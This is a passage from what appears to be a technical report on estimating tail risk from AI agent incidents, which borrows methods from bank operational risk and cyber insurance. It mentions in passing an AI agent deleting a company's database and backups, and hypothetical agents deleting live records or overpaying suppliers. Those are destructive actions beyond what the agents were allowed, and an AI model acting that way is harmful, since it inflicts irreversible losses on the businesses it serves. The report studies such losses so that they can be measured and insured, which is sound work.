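The heavy-tail approximation works well for some lognormal costs and badly for others. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) tests it on 100 losses a year whose logarithms have a standard deviation of 2, and calls it "very bad". *Can the single-loss approximation method compete with the standard monte carlo simulation* supports Degen's criticism but reports "astonishingly exact results" for a lognormal model fitted to real operational losses. The value-at-risk level probably explains part of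 the difference. In the first test, an average year costs 739 times the median loss. The uncorrected formula gives only 483 times the median at the 90% level, which is plainly too low. At 99.9% it gives about 5,060 times the median, and adding the mean raises that by just 15%.

The mean correction fails when the tail index is close to 1. Opdyke gives an example with 25 losses a year and a tail index of about 1.005 in this report's notation. The corrected formula gives $289 million, while a simulation of one billion years gives $241 million. The correction adds $50 million, but most of the mean comes from losses far above the value at risk, which hardly ever occur in the years that the formula describes. For the log-gamma distribution with the same tail index, the corrected formula gives $40 billion and the simulation $23 million. To fix this, Opdyke interpolates between the formulas for finite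 and infinite means. Modellers who average thousands of simulated estimates need a safeguard like this, because a single estimate of α near 1 can distort the average.

Finally, the approximation assumes that incidents are independent. If one faulty update causes 10,000 losses of $30,000 each, the total is $300 million, but a formula based on the chance of one very large loss would not account for it unless the modeller counted the losses as a single event.

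## Fitting a severity distribution to a few losses

The single-loss formula calculates a 1,000-year loss using the tail index α, which the operator has to estimate from past incidents. With only a few dozen known costs, the range of possible 1,000-year losses is too wide to determine how much capital to hold. The usual methods also assume that large losses follow a power law, and a few dozen losses are rarely enough to confirm this.

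### Peaks over a threshold

Small losses carry little information about very large ones. The peaks-over-threshold method therefore sets aside every loss below a chosen threshold u and models only the excesses, Y = X − u. Mathematicians showed in the 1970s that for most severity distributions in common use, the excesses approach a generalised Pareto distribution as u rises:

P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

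Here β sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ. As ξ approaches zero, the distribution becomes exponential with mean β. Above a threshold of $10,000, the even fleet, whose incidents cost $10,000 plus an exponential amount, has ξ = 0 and β = $20,000, and the Pareto fleet with α = 1.5 has ξ = 0.67 and β = $6,667.

The modeller fits ξ and β by maximum likelihood, counts the average number of incidents above the threshold each year, λᵤ, and puts all three into a version of the single-loss formula:

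VaR_q(S) ≈ u + (β/ξ) × [(λᵤ/(1 − q))^ξ − 1]

*Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) applies the method to cyber losses and adds a regression that lets the parameters differ between kinds of event. Agent incidents may need the same treatment, since losses from mistaken payments and from deleted databases probably have different tails.

### The Hill estimator

A modeller who is willing to assume an exact power law above u can use a simpler method. If X follows a Pareto distribution above u, then ln(X/u) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The Hill estimator takes the k losses above the threshold, averages their logarithms and inverts the result:

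α̂ = k / Σ ln(Xᵢ/u)

For losses of $20,000, $40,000 and $80,000 and a threshold of $10,000, the natural logarithms of each loss divided by the threshold are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, so the estimate of the Pareto tail index α is 1/1.39 = 0.72. The standard error is about α/√k, where k is the number of losses. With three losses, that is more than half the estimate.

Many researchers have instead plotted a histogram on logarithmic axes and measured the slope of a straight line through it. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) compared this method with maximum likelihood, which is equivalent to the Hill estimator here, on 10,000 simulated values with a true tail index of 1.5. (They define the exponent differently, so their figures are higher by 1.) Maximum likelihood gave 1.50. The straight line gave 0.39 or 0.19, depending on the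 widths of the histogram's bars, and its error estimates did not reveal the problem.

### Twenty-five known costs

Suppose the fleet's operator has reliable cost figures for a random 25 of its 100 incidents, and the Hill estimate above $10,000 is α = 1.2. The standard error is 1.2/√25 = 0.24, so the 95% interval is 1.2 ± 0.47, or 0.73 to 1.67.

| | α = 0.73 | α = 1.2 | α = 1.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
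| 99.9% annual loss, single-loss formula | $71 billion | $147 million | $10 million |
| Expected annual loss | Infinite | $6.0 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected annual loss, counting at most $1 million per incident | $10.1 million | $4.0 million | $2.4 million |

The 1,000-year loss at one end of the interval is about 7,000 times the loss at the other, and the operator can't tell whether its expected loss is finite. In the bottom row, a $1 million limit on each incident reduces the range of the insurer's expected costs to a factor of only about four, because the operator, not the insurer, pays for the part of the tail that nobody can estimate.

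The α/√k rule is rough for 25 losses. An exact interval for α, based on the chi-squared distribution, runs from 0.78 to 1.71 and implies a 1,000-year loss between $8 million and $27 billion.

A single incident can also change the estimate substantially. If the largest of the 25 losses was $200,000, which is typical for this tail, leaving it out raises α to 1.35 and cuts the 1,000-year loss from $147 million to $52 million. If the operator finds a 26th incident that cost $1 million, α drops to 1.02 and the 1,000-year loss rises to $780 million. With α = 1.2, a fleet of this size would have an incident above $1 million about once every two and a half years on average.

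More data narrows the interval slowly. Getting it to between 1.1 and 1.3 would take about 550 incidents with known costs, and the estimated 1,000-year loss would still range from $70 million to $350 million.

The generalised Pareto distribution is more flexible, but it requires estimating a second parameter from the same losses. The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, so if a fit to these 25 losses gave the same estimate of α, its 95% interval would be roughly 0.6 to 9. With α near 9, the tail would be so light that the fleet's worst years would look much like its ordinary ones.

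### Where the tail begins

All of this assumes the threshold has already been chosen. Setting it too low biases the estimate by including ordinary losses that don't follow the tail distribution, while setting it too high makes the estimate noisy because too few losses remain.

Take the industry described earlier, with 1,000 incidents a year and lognormal costs with a median of $10,000. A lognormal distribution has no tail index, but the Hill estimator still produces a number:

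| Threshold | Incidents above it in a year | Typical Hill estimate | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 500 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| $100,000 | 125 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| $1 million | 11 | 1.5 | 0.45 |

At the lowest threshold, the estimate is precise but badly wrong, because it implies an infinite mean when the true mean is $74,000. The estimate at the highest threshold is closer to how very large losses behave, but it uses only 11 incidents from a whole industry.

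Modellers often plot the estimate against the threshold and judge by eye where it levels off. Another practice, common in finance, is to use only the largest √n or the largest tenth of n losses. For the fleet's 100 incidents, both rules keep ten, and with α = 1.2 the 95% interval would widen to between 0.46 and 1.94. Automatic methods make the choice of threshold repeatable, but they can't make up for a shortage of large losses. Clauset and colleagues prefer to try every threshold and keep the one at which the fitted power law lies closest to the data. In a deliberately difficult test, this worked well with about 1,000 or more observations in the tail, which the fleet would take ten years to record even if every incident belonged in the tail. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) proposes another automatic method, designed for skewed data such as cyber losses.

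### Three curves through the same losses

The choice of distribution can matter even more than the choice of threshold. One candidate from banking is the g-and-h distribution, which starts with a standard normal variable Z and stretches it:

X = A + B × ((e^(gZ) − 1)/g) × e^(hZ²/2)

The parameter g skews the distribution, and h makes the tail heavier. When h is above zero, the tail eventually becomes a power law with index 1/h.

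The table compares three models of the fleet's incidents above $10,000. The first is the Pareto distribution with α = 1.2. The second is the upper half of a g-and-h distribution with g = 0.9, h = 0.3, A = $10,000 and B = $9,000. The third is the upper half of a lognormal distribution with a median of $10,000 and a log-scale standard deviation of 1.04.

| | Pareto | g-and-h | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
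| Median incident | $18,000 | $19,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost exceeded by 1 incident in 10 | $68,000 | $61,000 | $56,000 |
| Cost exceeded by 1 incident in 100 | $464,000 | $258,000 | $147,000 |
| Cost exceeded by 1 incident in 100,000 | $147 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| 99.9% annual loss, including ordinary incidents | $153 million | $13 million | $4 million |

Samples from any of the three distributions would give an average Hill estimate of about 1.2, but only the Pareto distribution has that tail index. The g-and-h distribution has a tail index of 3.3, though its tail is close to a power law only at costs far above any in the operator's records.

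Twenty-five losses provide very little evidence for choosing between these curves. If the lognormal were true, the likelihood ratio favouring it over the Pareto would typically be only about three to one. An operator who picked the wrong curve would hold either nearly 40 times the money it needed or about a fortieth of it.

### Testing for a power law

Clauset and colleagues set out a procedure for checking whether a power law is plausible. The modeller first fits the threshold and the exponent, then measures the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data. The modeller then simulates many datasets from the fitted power law, fits a new power law to each and measures its gap in the same way. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets that have a larger gap than the real one. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less.

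Passing the test only means the data don't rule out a power law. In simulations with 100 observations or fewer, samples from lognormal and exponential distributions also passed, on average. The last step is therefore a likelihood ratio test, which compares the power law directly with each alternative and checks whether chance could explain the difference in fit.

They applied the procedure to 24 datasets that other researchers had suspected of following power laws, from earthquakes to book sales. Seventeen passed the first test, but the evidence for a power law was convincing for only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. The comparison ruled out the lognormal only for the sizes of web downloads, a dataset of 226,386 records that also failed the power-law test. Over the range that most datasets cover, the power-law and lognormal curves nearly coincide.

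Their data on US power cuts is probably the closest in size to what an operator of AI agents might collect. It has 211 events, 59 of them in the tail, and the estimated tail index is 1.3 with an uncertainty of 0.3. The data were consistent with a power law, but the test could not rule out a lognormal or even an exponential distribution. If the operator of the invented fleet couldn't rule out the exponential, it couldn't tell whether it was running the Pareto fleet or the even one.

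When the tests can't distinguish between distributions, Clauset and colleagues advise looking for a reason to expect one over another. For agents, that would mean studying how damage spreads. If an agent's permissions confine it to one customer's records, the loss from a mistake is limited. The limit is much higher for an agent that can push an update to every customer.

### What banks found in their losses

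*The Modelling of Operational Risk* (2004), by Moscadelli of the Bank of Italy, applied these methods to a much larger dataset of more than 47,000 losses from 89 banks. The Basel Committee had collected the losses in 2002 and sorted them into eight business lines. Moscadelli fitted generalised Pareto tails and found ξ significantly above 1 in several lines, including corporate finance, trading, and payment and settlement, which would make the expected loss in those lines infinite. Pooling the banks provided enough large losses to fit the tails, but it also mixed big institutions with small ones, and a mixture can look heavier-tailed than any of its members over the range of the data.

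*A Tale of Tails*, by Dutta and Perry, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared the common severity models with new techniques, the best known being the g-and-h distribution, and reported that the new ones performed consistently better. According to *Boston Fed assess op risk models*, a trade news report, they concluded that operational risk can be modelled, but that extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind the generalised Pareto fit, may not be appropriate for it. This would be expected if bank losses resemble the middle column of the table above, where a threshold low enough to leave some data is too low for the losses above it to follow a power law.

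De Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan reported a more optimistic result in *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques*. They found that models of losses at six large international banks gave similar results from bank to bank, and that these were consistent with the capital figures the banks had published. This is decent evidence that the banks' losses were alike, but weaker evidence that anyone had estimated the extremes correctly, because the published figures came from the banks' own models, not from observed 1,000-year losses.

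In *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data*, Cope, Mignola and colleagues asked whether banks had enough internal or external data to measure the 99.9th percentile of annual losses. Mignola (2010), in a talk titled *Challenges in measuring operational risks from loss data*, called this standard "extremely challenging" and many of the difficulties "insurmountable". The fleet's operator, for example, would have to extend a curve fitted to 25 costs to estimate the cost of a one-in-100,000 incident.

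### Tail indices for cyber losses

Cyber incidents are a closer comparison, and several studies estimate their tail index to be below 1. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 breaches of personal data between 2000 and 2008, mostly in the United States. Above about 70,000 stolen identities, the number per breach followed a power law with an index of 0.7 ± 0.1. The index was similar for businesses, universities, governments and medical institutions, and stayed stable while the number of breaches rose steeply. Below 70,000, the distribution departed from the power law, which they attributed mainly to unreported small breaches.

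They also found that the largest breaches grew with an organisation's number of employees raised to the power 1.3, so an organisation with ten times as many employees could have a worst breach about 20 times larger. An operator that pools incident data from companies of different sizes would need to allow for a similar effect.

These figures count identities, not dollars. If the cost of a breach is proportional to the number of identities, the tail index for cost is also 0.7. But if cost rises only with the square root of that number, because a company pays for one investigation and one set of lawyers however many people are affected, the index for cost is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and the mean cost is finite.

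Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, used dollar losses from two databases. They took 5,789 incidents with known financial losses from the commercial database Advisen and 2,123 cyber losses above $100,000 from a database of operational losses. They also used a third source that counts only breached records. With the Hill estimator, a rank-based estimator and a formal method for choosing the threshold, they found infinite means in most cases. In the version they published in 2025, the tail index is below 1 for every type of cyber data they examined.

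Eling and colleagues used the introduction of US breach-notification laws to check whether selective reporting had distorted their data, and found no strong evidence of a serious problem. The 2023 version reports no significant change in loss severity over time, but the 2025 version finds that losses from malicious events have become more severe since 2018. They also cite a 2021 study by Woods and co-authors in which a gamma distribution, which isn't heavy-tailed, fitted better.

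The split between malicious and negligent events may be the most useful part for AI agents. In the 2023 version, the tail of malicious losses grew heavier over time, while the tail of negligent losses, which include system errors and accidental disclosures, stayed the same or became lighter. A coding agent that deletes a database by mistake is more like the negligent losses.

The lowest published estimates of the tail index are the least reliable. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, fitted 3,792 losses from Advisen by industry and got maximum likelihood estimates of the index between 0.09 and 0.38. These fits start from the smallest loss in each industry, which was $1 for the information sector. With an index of 0.09 and a $1 starting point, about 90 of that sector's 668 losses should have exceeded $5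 billion, but the largest was $5 billion. The 0.09 estimate comes from a threshold set far too low, so it shouldn't be used to model large losses.

Their more important result is that the few largest losses can greatly change both the tail index and the insurance premium. Peters and colleagues doubted many of the biggest entries, because billion-dollar totals are often rounded and courts may award sums that nobody ever pays in full. They recalculated the tail index without some of those entries in the five industries with the most incidents. In finance and administrative services, the index rose above 1 as soon as they dropped any of them. They also calculated the highest premium that a risk-averse company worth $1 billion would pay for up to $100 million of cover. Dropping the largest losses reduced that premium by up to 86% in finance, 93% in administrative services and more than 99% in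 the other three industries.

Neither version is clearly right. If the doubtful losses are real, leaving them out removes the events that insurance is meant to cover, but if they are inflated, including them makes cover look unaffordable. Together, the studies make an index below 1 plausible for cyber losses in dollars, but do not establish it. Researchers are still studying the question, including for insured cyber risks in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026).

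### The missing fit for agent losses

The main published attempts to measure agent risk do not fit a tail to dollar losses. Xu and colleagues, for example, assumed their severities and had only 31 public cases to set the dollar scale. An insurer or an AI company may have fitted a tail privately.

Even if all 31 public cases had reliable costs and belonged in the tail, an estimate of 1.2 would have a 95% interval of 0.78 to 1.62. This interval does not account for reporting bias.

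An operator with few losses could use a tail index from cyber risk instead, but the result could be very different. With Maillart and Sornette's index of 0.7, the invented fleet's 1,000-year loss would be about $139 billion, roughly 950 times the figure from the fleet's own estimate of 1.2. The operator's 25 known costs are only just enough to rule out an index of 0.7.

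## Whether small mishaps predict large accidents

With a tail index α of 1.2, the single-loss formula gives the invented fleet a 1,000-year loss of $147 million. That is more than 700 times the largest of the operator's 25 known costs, which was about $200,000. The $147 million figure could be wrong even if α were known exactly, because large accidents may not lie on the same curve as small ones.

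### What the extrapolation assumes

An operator who extends the curve relies on three premises:

- small and large losses come from the same process;
- the tail keeps its shape beyond the largest loss on record;
- nothing important changes as losses grow, such as how people respond or how many victims there are.

*Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (Sornette, 2009) describes the view behind using small mishaps to predict large accidents, which is that a great earthquake is an earthquake that started small and did not stop. In a simple model of this process, an incident starts at $10,000, and at each step either someone stops it or the damage doubles. If the chance of doubling is always 43.5%, costs roughly follow a power law with α = 1.2. The worst incident on record doubled about four times, while a $147 million loss needs about 14 doublings. If the chance of doubling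 rose to 60% above $10 million, a loss of more than $164 million would be 3.6 times as likely, but the operator's records would look the same because no recorded incident has come close to $10 million.

A deleted database fits this pattern fairly well. An agent with too much access can run the same command on a worthless copy or on a company's main records, and the cost depends on what the database held and whether the backups survived. The loss curve has an upper limit, though, because a company can't lose more than it owns.

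If a faulty payment agent overpays every supplier by $300, the loss grows until somebody notices, and a daily spending limit slows that growth. But a thief who takes over the agent will look for the largest balance, so a record of clerical errors is little help in predicting thefts. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) gives some idea of how theft losses are distributed. In its data on attacks against cryptocurrency systems, fewer than 50 incidents account for about 80% of the losses. It reports a power law with an exponent of about 1.33, but the fit has a p-value below 0.001, which normally counts against a power law. A curve fitted to these data would also not describe collapses such as Terra and FTX. The paper excludes those collapses, which total more than $70 billion in losses, because the emergency controls it studies could not have stopped them.

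An agent that disables a shared service breaks the premises most clearly. The loss jumps from one firm to every firm that uses the service, and its size depends on the number of users, not on how bad the agent's mistake was. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models this by giving each incident a separate probability s of becoming a common loss. With an average of λ incidents a year, the chance of at least one common loss is

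1 − e^(−sλ)

If none of the fleet's 100 incidents spread to other firms, the rule of three puts s, the chance that an incident spreads, below 3% with 95% confidence. The chance of a loss shared across firms in a year is 95% if s is 3%, but 0.1% if s is one in 100,000. The operator can't narrow this range using its list of costs.

Some disasters have no small version. *Dark Speculation* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that helps someone make and release a biological weapon, and points out that even the simplest frequency-severity model requires a loss distribution for such an event. Data on small incidents, such as deleted databases, can't provide that distribution.

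### Cyber cats and cyber kittens

The most direct test of extrapolation comes from cyber insurance. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues asked whether small cyber events that hit several organisations follow the same curve as catastrophes. They call an event a "cyber cat" if it costs $1 billion or more and a "cyber kitten" if it costs less.

The researchers took insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and used Google's Gemini model to separate isolated losses from those with a shared cause. They found more than 150 "kittens", small events in which a shared cause affected at least two victims, linked to more than 5,000 claims. The claims also covered four catastrophes: the attacks on MOVEit, Change Healthcare and CDK Global, and the faulty CrowdStrike update. The researchers checked 600 of the labelled claims by hand and found four mistakes.

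Claims don't capture the full economic loss, because insurers don't pay the part below the deductible or above the limit, and some claims were still open. Henderson and colleagues therefore measured an event's size by the number of organisations that claimed for it, weighted to allow for years with fewer claims in the data. This is a rough but reasonable proxy for cost. All four catastrophes were among the ten largest events, and three of them were the three largest.

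The researchers then applied the tests of Clauset and colleagues. The p-value was 0.524, far above the 0.1 cut-off, so a power law is plausible. A lognormal distribution and a power law with an exponential cut-off both fitted slightly better, but not significantly so. Henderson and colleagues kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case. They fitted it to 10,000 resampled versions of the data and averaged the time between events of each size:

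| Size compared with MOVEit | Average years between events | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 10 times | 28 | 40 |
| 100 times | 206 | 621 |
| 250 times | 474 | 1,904 |
| 1,000 times | 906 | 4,486 |

They estimate that an event 100 times the size of MOVEit would cost $100 billion to $250 billion, and call this "catastrophic, but not extraordinary relative to other insurance lines". Five natural disasters in the past 20 years cost more than $100 billion each.

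The 206-year estimate is unreliable. Its standard deviation is three times the estimate, and averaging waiting times makes disasters look rarer than they are. If half the resamples implied one event every 20 years and the other half one every 400, the average wait would be 210 years, but the average annual chance would be 2.6%, or one event every 38 years. The last row also looks wrong. Averages over pure power laws must rise at least as steeply between 250 and 1,000 times as between 100 and 250, which would put the final figure at about 1,670 years or more.

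Past cyber catastrophes provide a partial check on the model. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. The model predicts one event ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years, but Henderson and colleagues count nine in the 28 years to 2026. They respond that 82% of the losses on the list date from 1998 to 2004, and that victim counts don't translate exactly into dollars. The list is also rough. Its two largest entries, the SoBig and MyDoom worms at about $73 billion each, rely on estimates from mi2g, a firm that critics accused of spreading fear about cyberterrorism. Either those estimates are right and the process behind these losses has changed since 2004, or they are wrong and the list can't test the model.

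The most important limitation for AI agents is that Henderson and colleagues left out losses at single companies, including very large ones such as the Marriott and Capital One breaches. Their results support using small shared failures to predict large ones, but they do not show that a deleted database at one company predicts anything about a shared failure. An insurer that wanted to repeat the study for agents would need a record of faults that hit two, five or 20 customers at once.

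### Ten times larger, 5.5 times rarer

The fitted exponent of 1.74 describes the density of event sizes. The exponent for the chance of exceeding a given size is lower by 1, so the tail index is 0.74 and an event ten times larger is 10^0.74 = 5.5 times rarer. (The paper prints −1.74 in this calculation, but its answer matches −0.74.) The five- to sevenfold drop that Henderson and colleagues report corresponds to an index between 0.70 and 0.85.

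Every value in that range implies an infinite mean. An event that is ten times larger but only 5.5 times rarer adds 1.8 times as much to the expected annual loss. The next tenfold step adds 1.8 times as much again, so the total grows without limit. Henderson and colleagues don't discuss this, although it undercuts their reassuring conclusion. Under a pure power law with this index, losses beyond the 206-year event contribute more to the expected loss than all smaller losses combined.

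The index describes the number of victims, not the dollar losses. Cost is more likely to be proportional to the number of victims than to the number of stolen identities, because each victim is an organisation with its own claim. But several things could limit the cost of very large events. During the NotPetya attack of 2017, companies that had not yet been affected switched off their computers to protect them. Johansmeyer argues elsewhere that digital damage is easier to reverse than hurricane damage, which requires repairs at tens of thousands of physical sites. That argument depends on working backups, and the agent at PocketOS deleted the company's backups as well.

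Modellers can avoid extrapolating from small mishaps by constructing a disaster scenario and adding up its costs. An article from the American Academy of Actuaries describes a study that estimated losses from six extreme cyber events at $0.7 billion to $35 billion and judged them large but generally insurable. The insurance market Lloyd's of London put the cost of an attack on the global financial system at $3.5 trillion over five years. This method doesn't require assuming that small mishaps and large accidents arise from the same process, but its results depend heavily on which disaster the modeller imagines.

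### Dragon kings

Sornette thinks that some extreme events, which he calls dragon kings, lie above the curve that fits smaller events because they have different causes. For example, when a material breaks under stress, small cracks release energy in amounts that follow a power law, but the final rupture releases many times more than the largest crack before it.

Stock market crashes are his best-known example. The Nasdaq index falls 10% in one day about once every four years, or one trading day in 1,000. If daily falls were independent, three in a row would occur about once in four million years. Crashes of that size have happened repeatedly, because each fall makes the next more likely. Someone who studies each day separately will miss this, because a crash will appear as several smaller falls.

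If Sornette is right, the warning signs of a disaster are evidence of amplification, not the number of small losses. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), he reports that his group issued warnings before the 2006 peak in US house prices and before major falls in Chinese shares. An operator of AI agents might look for failures that trigger retries, or for agents that act on one another's errors.

Whether an event counts as a dragon king depends on the curve it is compared with. Janczura and Weron (2011) showed this in *Black swans or dragon kings?* using US catastrophe losses from 1990 to 2004. Two of the three largest losses looked like outliers against a Pareto distribution fitted to all the losses. Janczura and Weron then fitted a power law to the upper tail only, leaving out the top 1% of losses so that these could not influence the fit. The power law's index was 0.97, and the losses from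 Hurricane Andrew, the Northridge earthquake and the attack on the World Trade Center all fell within the 95% range.

The evidence is somewhat better for nuclear accidents. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, found that the four largest radiation releases, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, formed a cluster well above the curve for smaller ones. Adding a separate regime for them improved the fit (p = 0.04), but the test used only 15 events. For damage in dollars, the p-values were around 0.1. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings. The fleet's operator has only 25 known costs, which are too few to detect such a regime.

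### The accident triangle

Workplace safety specialists have argued about the same-process premise for decades. In the 1930s, Heinrich published data in which each major injury came with 29 minor injuries and 300 near misses. Many companies took this to mean that preventing minor injuries would prevent deaths. In the model of common losses above, this assumes s is fixed, so halving the number of incidents roughly halves the number of disasters.

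Taubitz, a global safety director at General Motors in the late 1980s, came to doubt that small mishaps predict large accidents. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, he and his colleagues noticed that the hazards that killed workers were unrelated to those that caused sprains and strains. Marriott goes further in *Triangular Fallacy*, arguing that few, if any, causal links connect minor and major accidents, so focusing on minor ones draws attention away from the hazards that kill.

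Records from US mines support a weaker version of the triangle. *The “Safety Triangle”* (2018) reports that, across 27,446 establishments from 2000 to 2012, less severe events at a mine helped to predict a later death there. The result depended on how the researchers defined severity. It is also compatible with Marriott's view, because a badly run mine would have more accidents of every kind even if minor ones never led to major ones. An insurer could use such a correlation to decide which customers to charge more, but it does not show that an operator who reduced small mishaps would have fewer disasters.

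Some safety specialists now focus on the minority of minor events that could easily have killed someone. A comparable event for agents would be one in which an agent deletes a worthless test file using a credential that also opens the live database. The deletion costs nothing, so the fleet's $10,000 threshold would exclude it, but analysts could learn more about a possible disaster from it than from a $15,000 billing error.

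### Safeguards that catch only small errors

Suppose the fleet has a tail index of 1.2, and its operator introduces a review that catches 90% of the incidents that would have cost less than $100,000 but none of the larger ones. The annual count falls from 100 to about 16. The 1,000-year loss is still $147 million, because the large incidents are as frequent as before.

The operator could easily get a wrong answer. If it updated the incident rate but kept α at 1.2, the single-loss formula would give $31 million. If it also refitted the tail above $10,000, the Hill estimate of α would drop to about 0.6, because large incidents now make up more of the record, and the formula would give roughly $100 billion. Fitting only the losses above $100,000 would avoid both errors but leave about six incidents a year for the fit.

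Nuclear power may have gone through something similar. Wheatley and colleagues compared accidents that cost more than $20 million before and after 1980. The accident at Three Mile Island had led to new training and emergency procedures shortly before then. The median cost fell from $283 million to $77 million, and accidents per reactor became less frequent over the following years. But the tail became much heavier. Before 1980, the chance of a larger loss fell exponentially with its size, while afterwards it followed a power law with an index of about 0.55. The comparison rests on 44 accidents before 1980 and 59 after, and better reporting of small accidents may explain part of the fall in the median.

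Trout and colleagues see early signs of the same pattern in AI. They argue that systems' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability, so the worst incidents are becoming more severe even as incidents per use decline. Their examples range from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025. These are individual cases, and having more users would also produce more extreme ones.

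### How a ceiling restores the mean

An infinite mean requires losses without an upper limit. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, point out that no bank can lose more than its entire value. A loss of $10 billion already ruins a bank worth $10 billion, so a loss of $15 billion is no worse for it. Cirillo and Taleb call these bounded losses "apparently infinite-mean" because the data rarely come close enough to the limit to reveal it.

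Their method takes a loss Y between a minimum L and a ceiling H and transforms it:

Z = L − H log((H − Y)/(H − L))

Z is almost equal to Y for losses far below the ceiling H, but goes to infinity as Y approaches H. The modeller fits a generalised Pareto tail to Z in the usual way, then converts the result back to Y and computes the mean. Cirillo and Taleb call this the shadow mean, because a simple average of the data doesn't show it. In a test on 1,000 simulated losses with a true mean of 5,940, the sample average was 3,516 and the shadow mean was 5,922. The test used the correct ceiling, but an operator would have to choose one.

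Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, compare this with two simpler methods. A modeller can exclude losses above the ceiling and rescale the remaining probabilities, or count every loss above the ceiling as equal to it. For the fleet with α = 0.9 and costs starting at $10,000, the average cost of an incident would be:

| Method | Ceiling of $1 billion | Ceiling of $1 trillion |
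|---|---|---|
| Exclude losses above the ceiling | $195,000 | $478,000 |
| Smooth transformation | $211,000 | $510,000 |
| Count them as equal to the ceiling | $226,000 | $541,000 |

The choice of ceiling matters much more than the method. With the last method, the formula for a ceiling C and a minimum cost θ is

E[min(X, C)] = θ × ((C/θ)^(1−α) − α)/(1 − α)

The heavier the tail of a loss distribution, the more its mean depends on the largest loss assumed possible. Wheatley and colleagues estimated the expected cost of nuclear accidents at about $1.5 billion a year if Fukushima was the worst possible accident, and $5.5 billion if one ten times as costly could happen.

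Changing the ceiling hardly affects value at risk as long as value at risk lies far below it. Cirillo and Taleb applied their method to Moscadelli's results for banks, in which six of the eight business lines had an estimated ξ above 1. For corporate finance, lowering the ceiling from 100 billion to 50 billion changed the 99% value at risk by less than 0.01% and reduced the expected shortfall by 13%.

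### Whose ceiling

Some harms have an obvious upper limit. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) uses the world's population as the limit on deaths from a pandemic. For an agent incident, the limit depends on whose losses the modeller counts. Cirillo and Taleb count only a bank's own losses and exclude any that spread through the financial system.

Take the fleet with α = 0.9 again. Suppose that its insurer pays the first $1 million of each incident, that the operator can pay up to $1 billion before it goes bankrupt, and that no incident can cost society more than $1 trillion. The expected annual loss of $54.1 million then divides as follows:

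| Who bears the loss | Part of each incident | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Up to $1 million | $6.8 million |
| Operator | From $1 million to $1 billion | $15.8 million |
| Everyone else | Above $1 billion | $31.5 million |

More than half of the expected loss falls on people other than the insurer and the operator. Their share comes entirely from incidents above $1 billion, which this fleet would have about once every 316 years. The insurer can price its own share without knowing whether the largest possible loss is $1 billion or $1 trillion, and the operator has little financial reason to prevent the part of the loss it could never pay.

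The insurer's limit protects the insurer less than the table suggests, because the limit applies to each policy separately. Taleb and Cirillo warn that a reinsurer, which insures other insurers, can hold many capped contracts on the same source of risk. If 1,000 customers run agents on the same AI model, one fault could hit them all, and an insurer that covers each for up to $1 million could owe up to $1 billion.

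Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could also cost society several trillion dollars in lost economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. They compare this with the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when terrorism insurance collapsed, halting construction projects and grounding aircraft.

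## Combining sparse records with outside data and expert judgement

The invented fleet has never had a loss above $10 million, so its operator can't tell from its records whether to expect one every ten years or every thousand. The operator has to estimate the frequency from other companies' losses and the judgement of people who know the system. Banks had the same problem with their rarest losses, and their regulators told them which sources to use.

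### What Basel II made banks combine

A bank that calculated its own capital under Basel II had to use four inputs: its own losses, relevant losses at other firms, scenario analysis, and factors reflecting its business environment and internal controls. In scenario analysis, experts estimate how often a severe event might happen and what it would cost. For an operator of AI agents, the control factors might include how much an agent can spend without approval and whether anyone has tested the backups.

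Each input makes up for a weakness in another. Banks had few very large losses of their own. *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference* (Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2006) points out that external databases tended to omit banks that had collapsed, whose losses matter most when modelling ruin. Neither internal nor external loss data would reflect a control that the bank introduced last month, but an expert could allow for it.

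Banks often improvised ways to combine these inputs. Some merged their own losses with external ones, which requires correcting for different reporting thresholds. Others took a weighted average of the internal and external incident rates, choosing the weight by judgement. *Dynamic operational risk* (2009) reports that prominent practitioners considered finding a statistically consistent method one of the field's most challenging problems.

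Shevchenko and Wüthrich show why the weight matters. Suppose an event happens once a century on average, but by chance falls within the first two years of a bank's records. From those records alone, the bank would estimate one event every two years, which is 50 times too often. The bank should still count the event, but give two years of data only a small weight.

### How credibility sets the weight

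Actuaries call the weight on an organisation's own records its credibility, Z:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × outside rate, with Z = n/(n + k)

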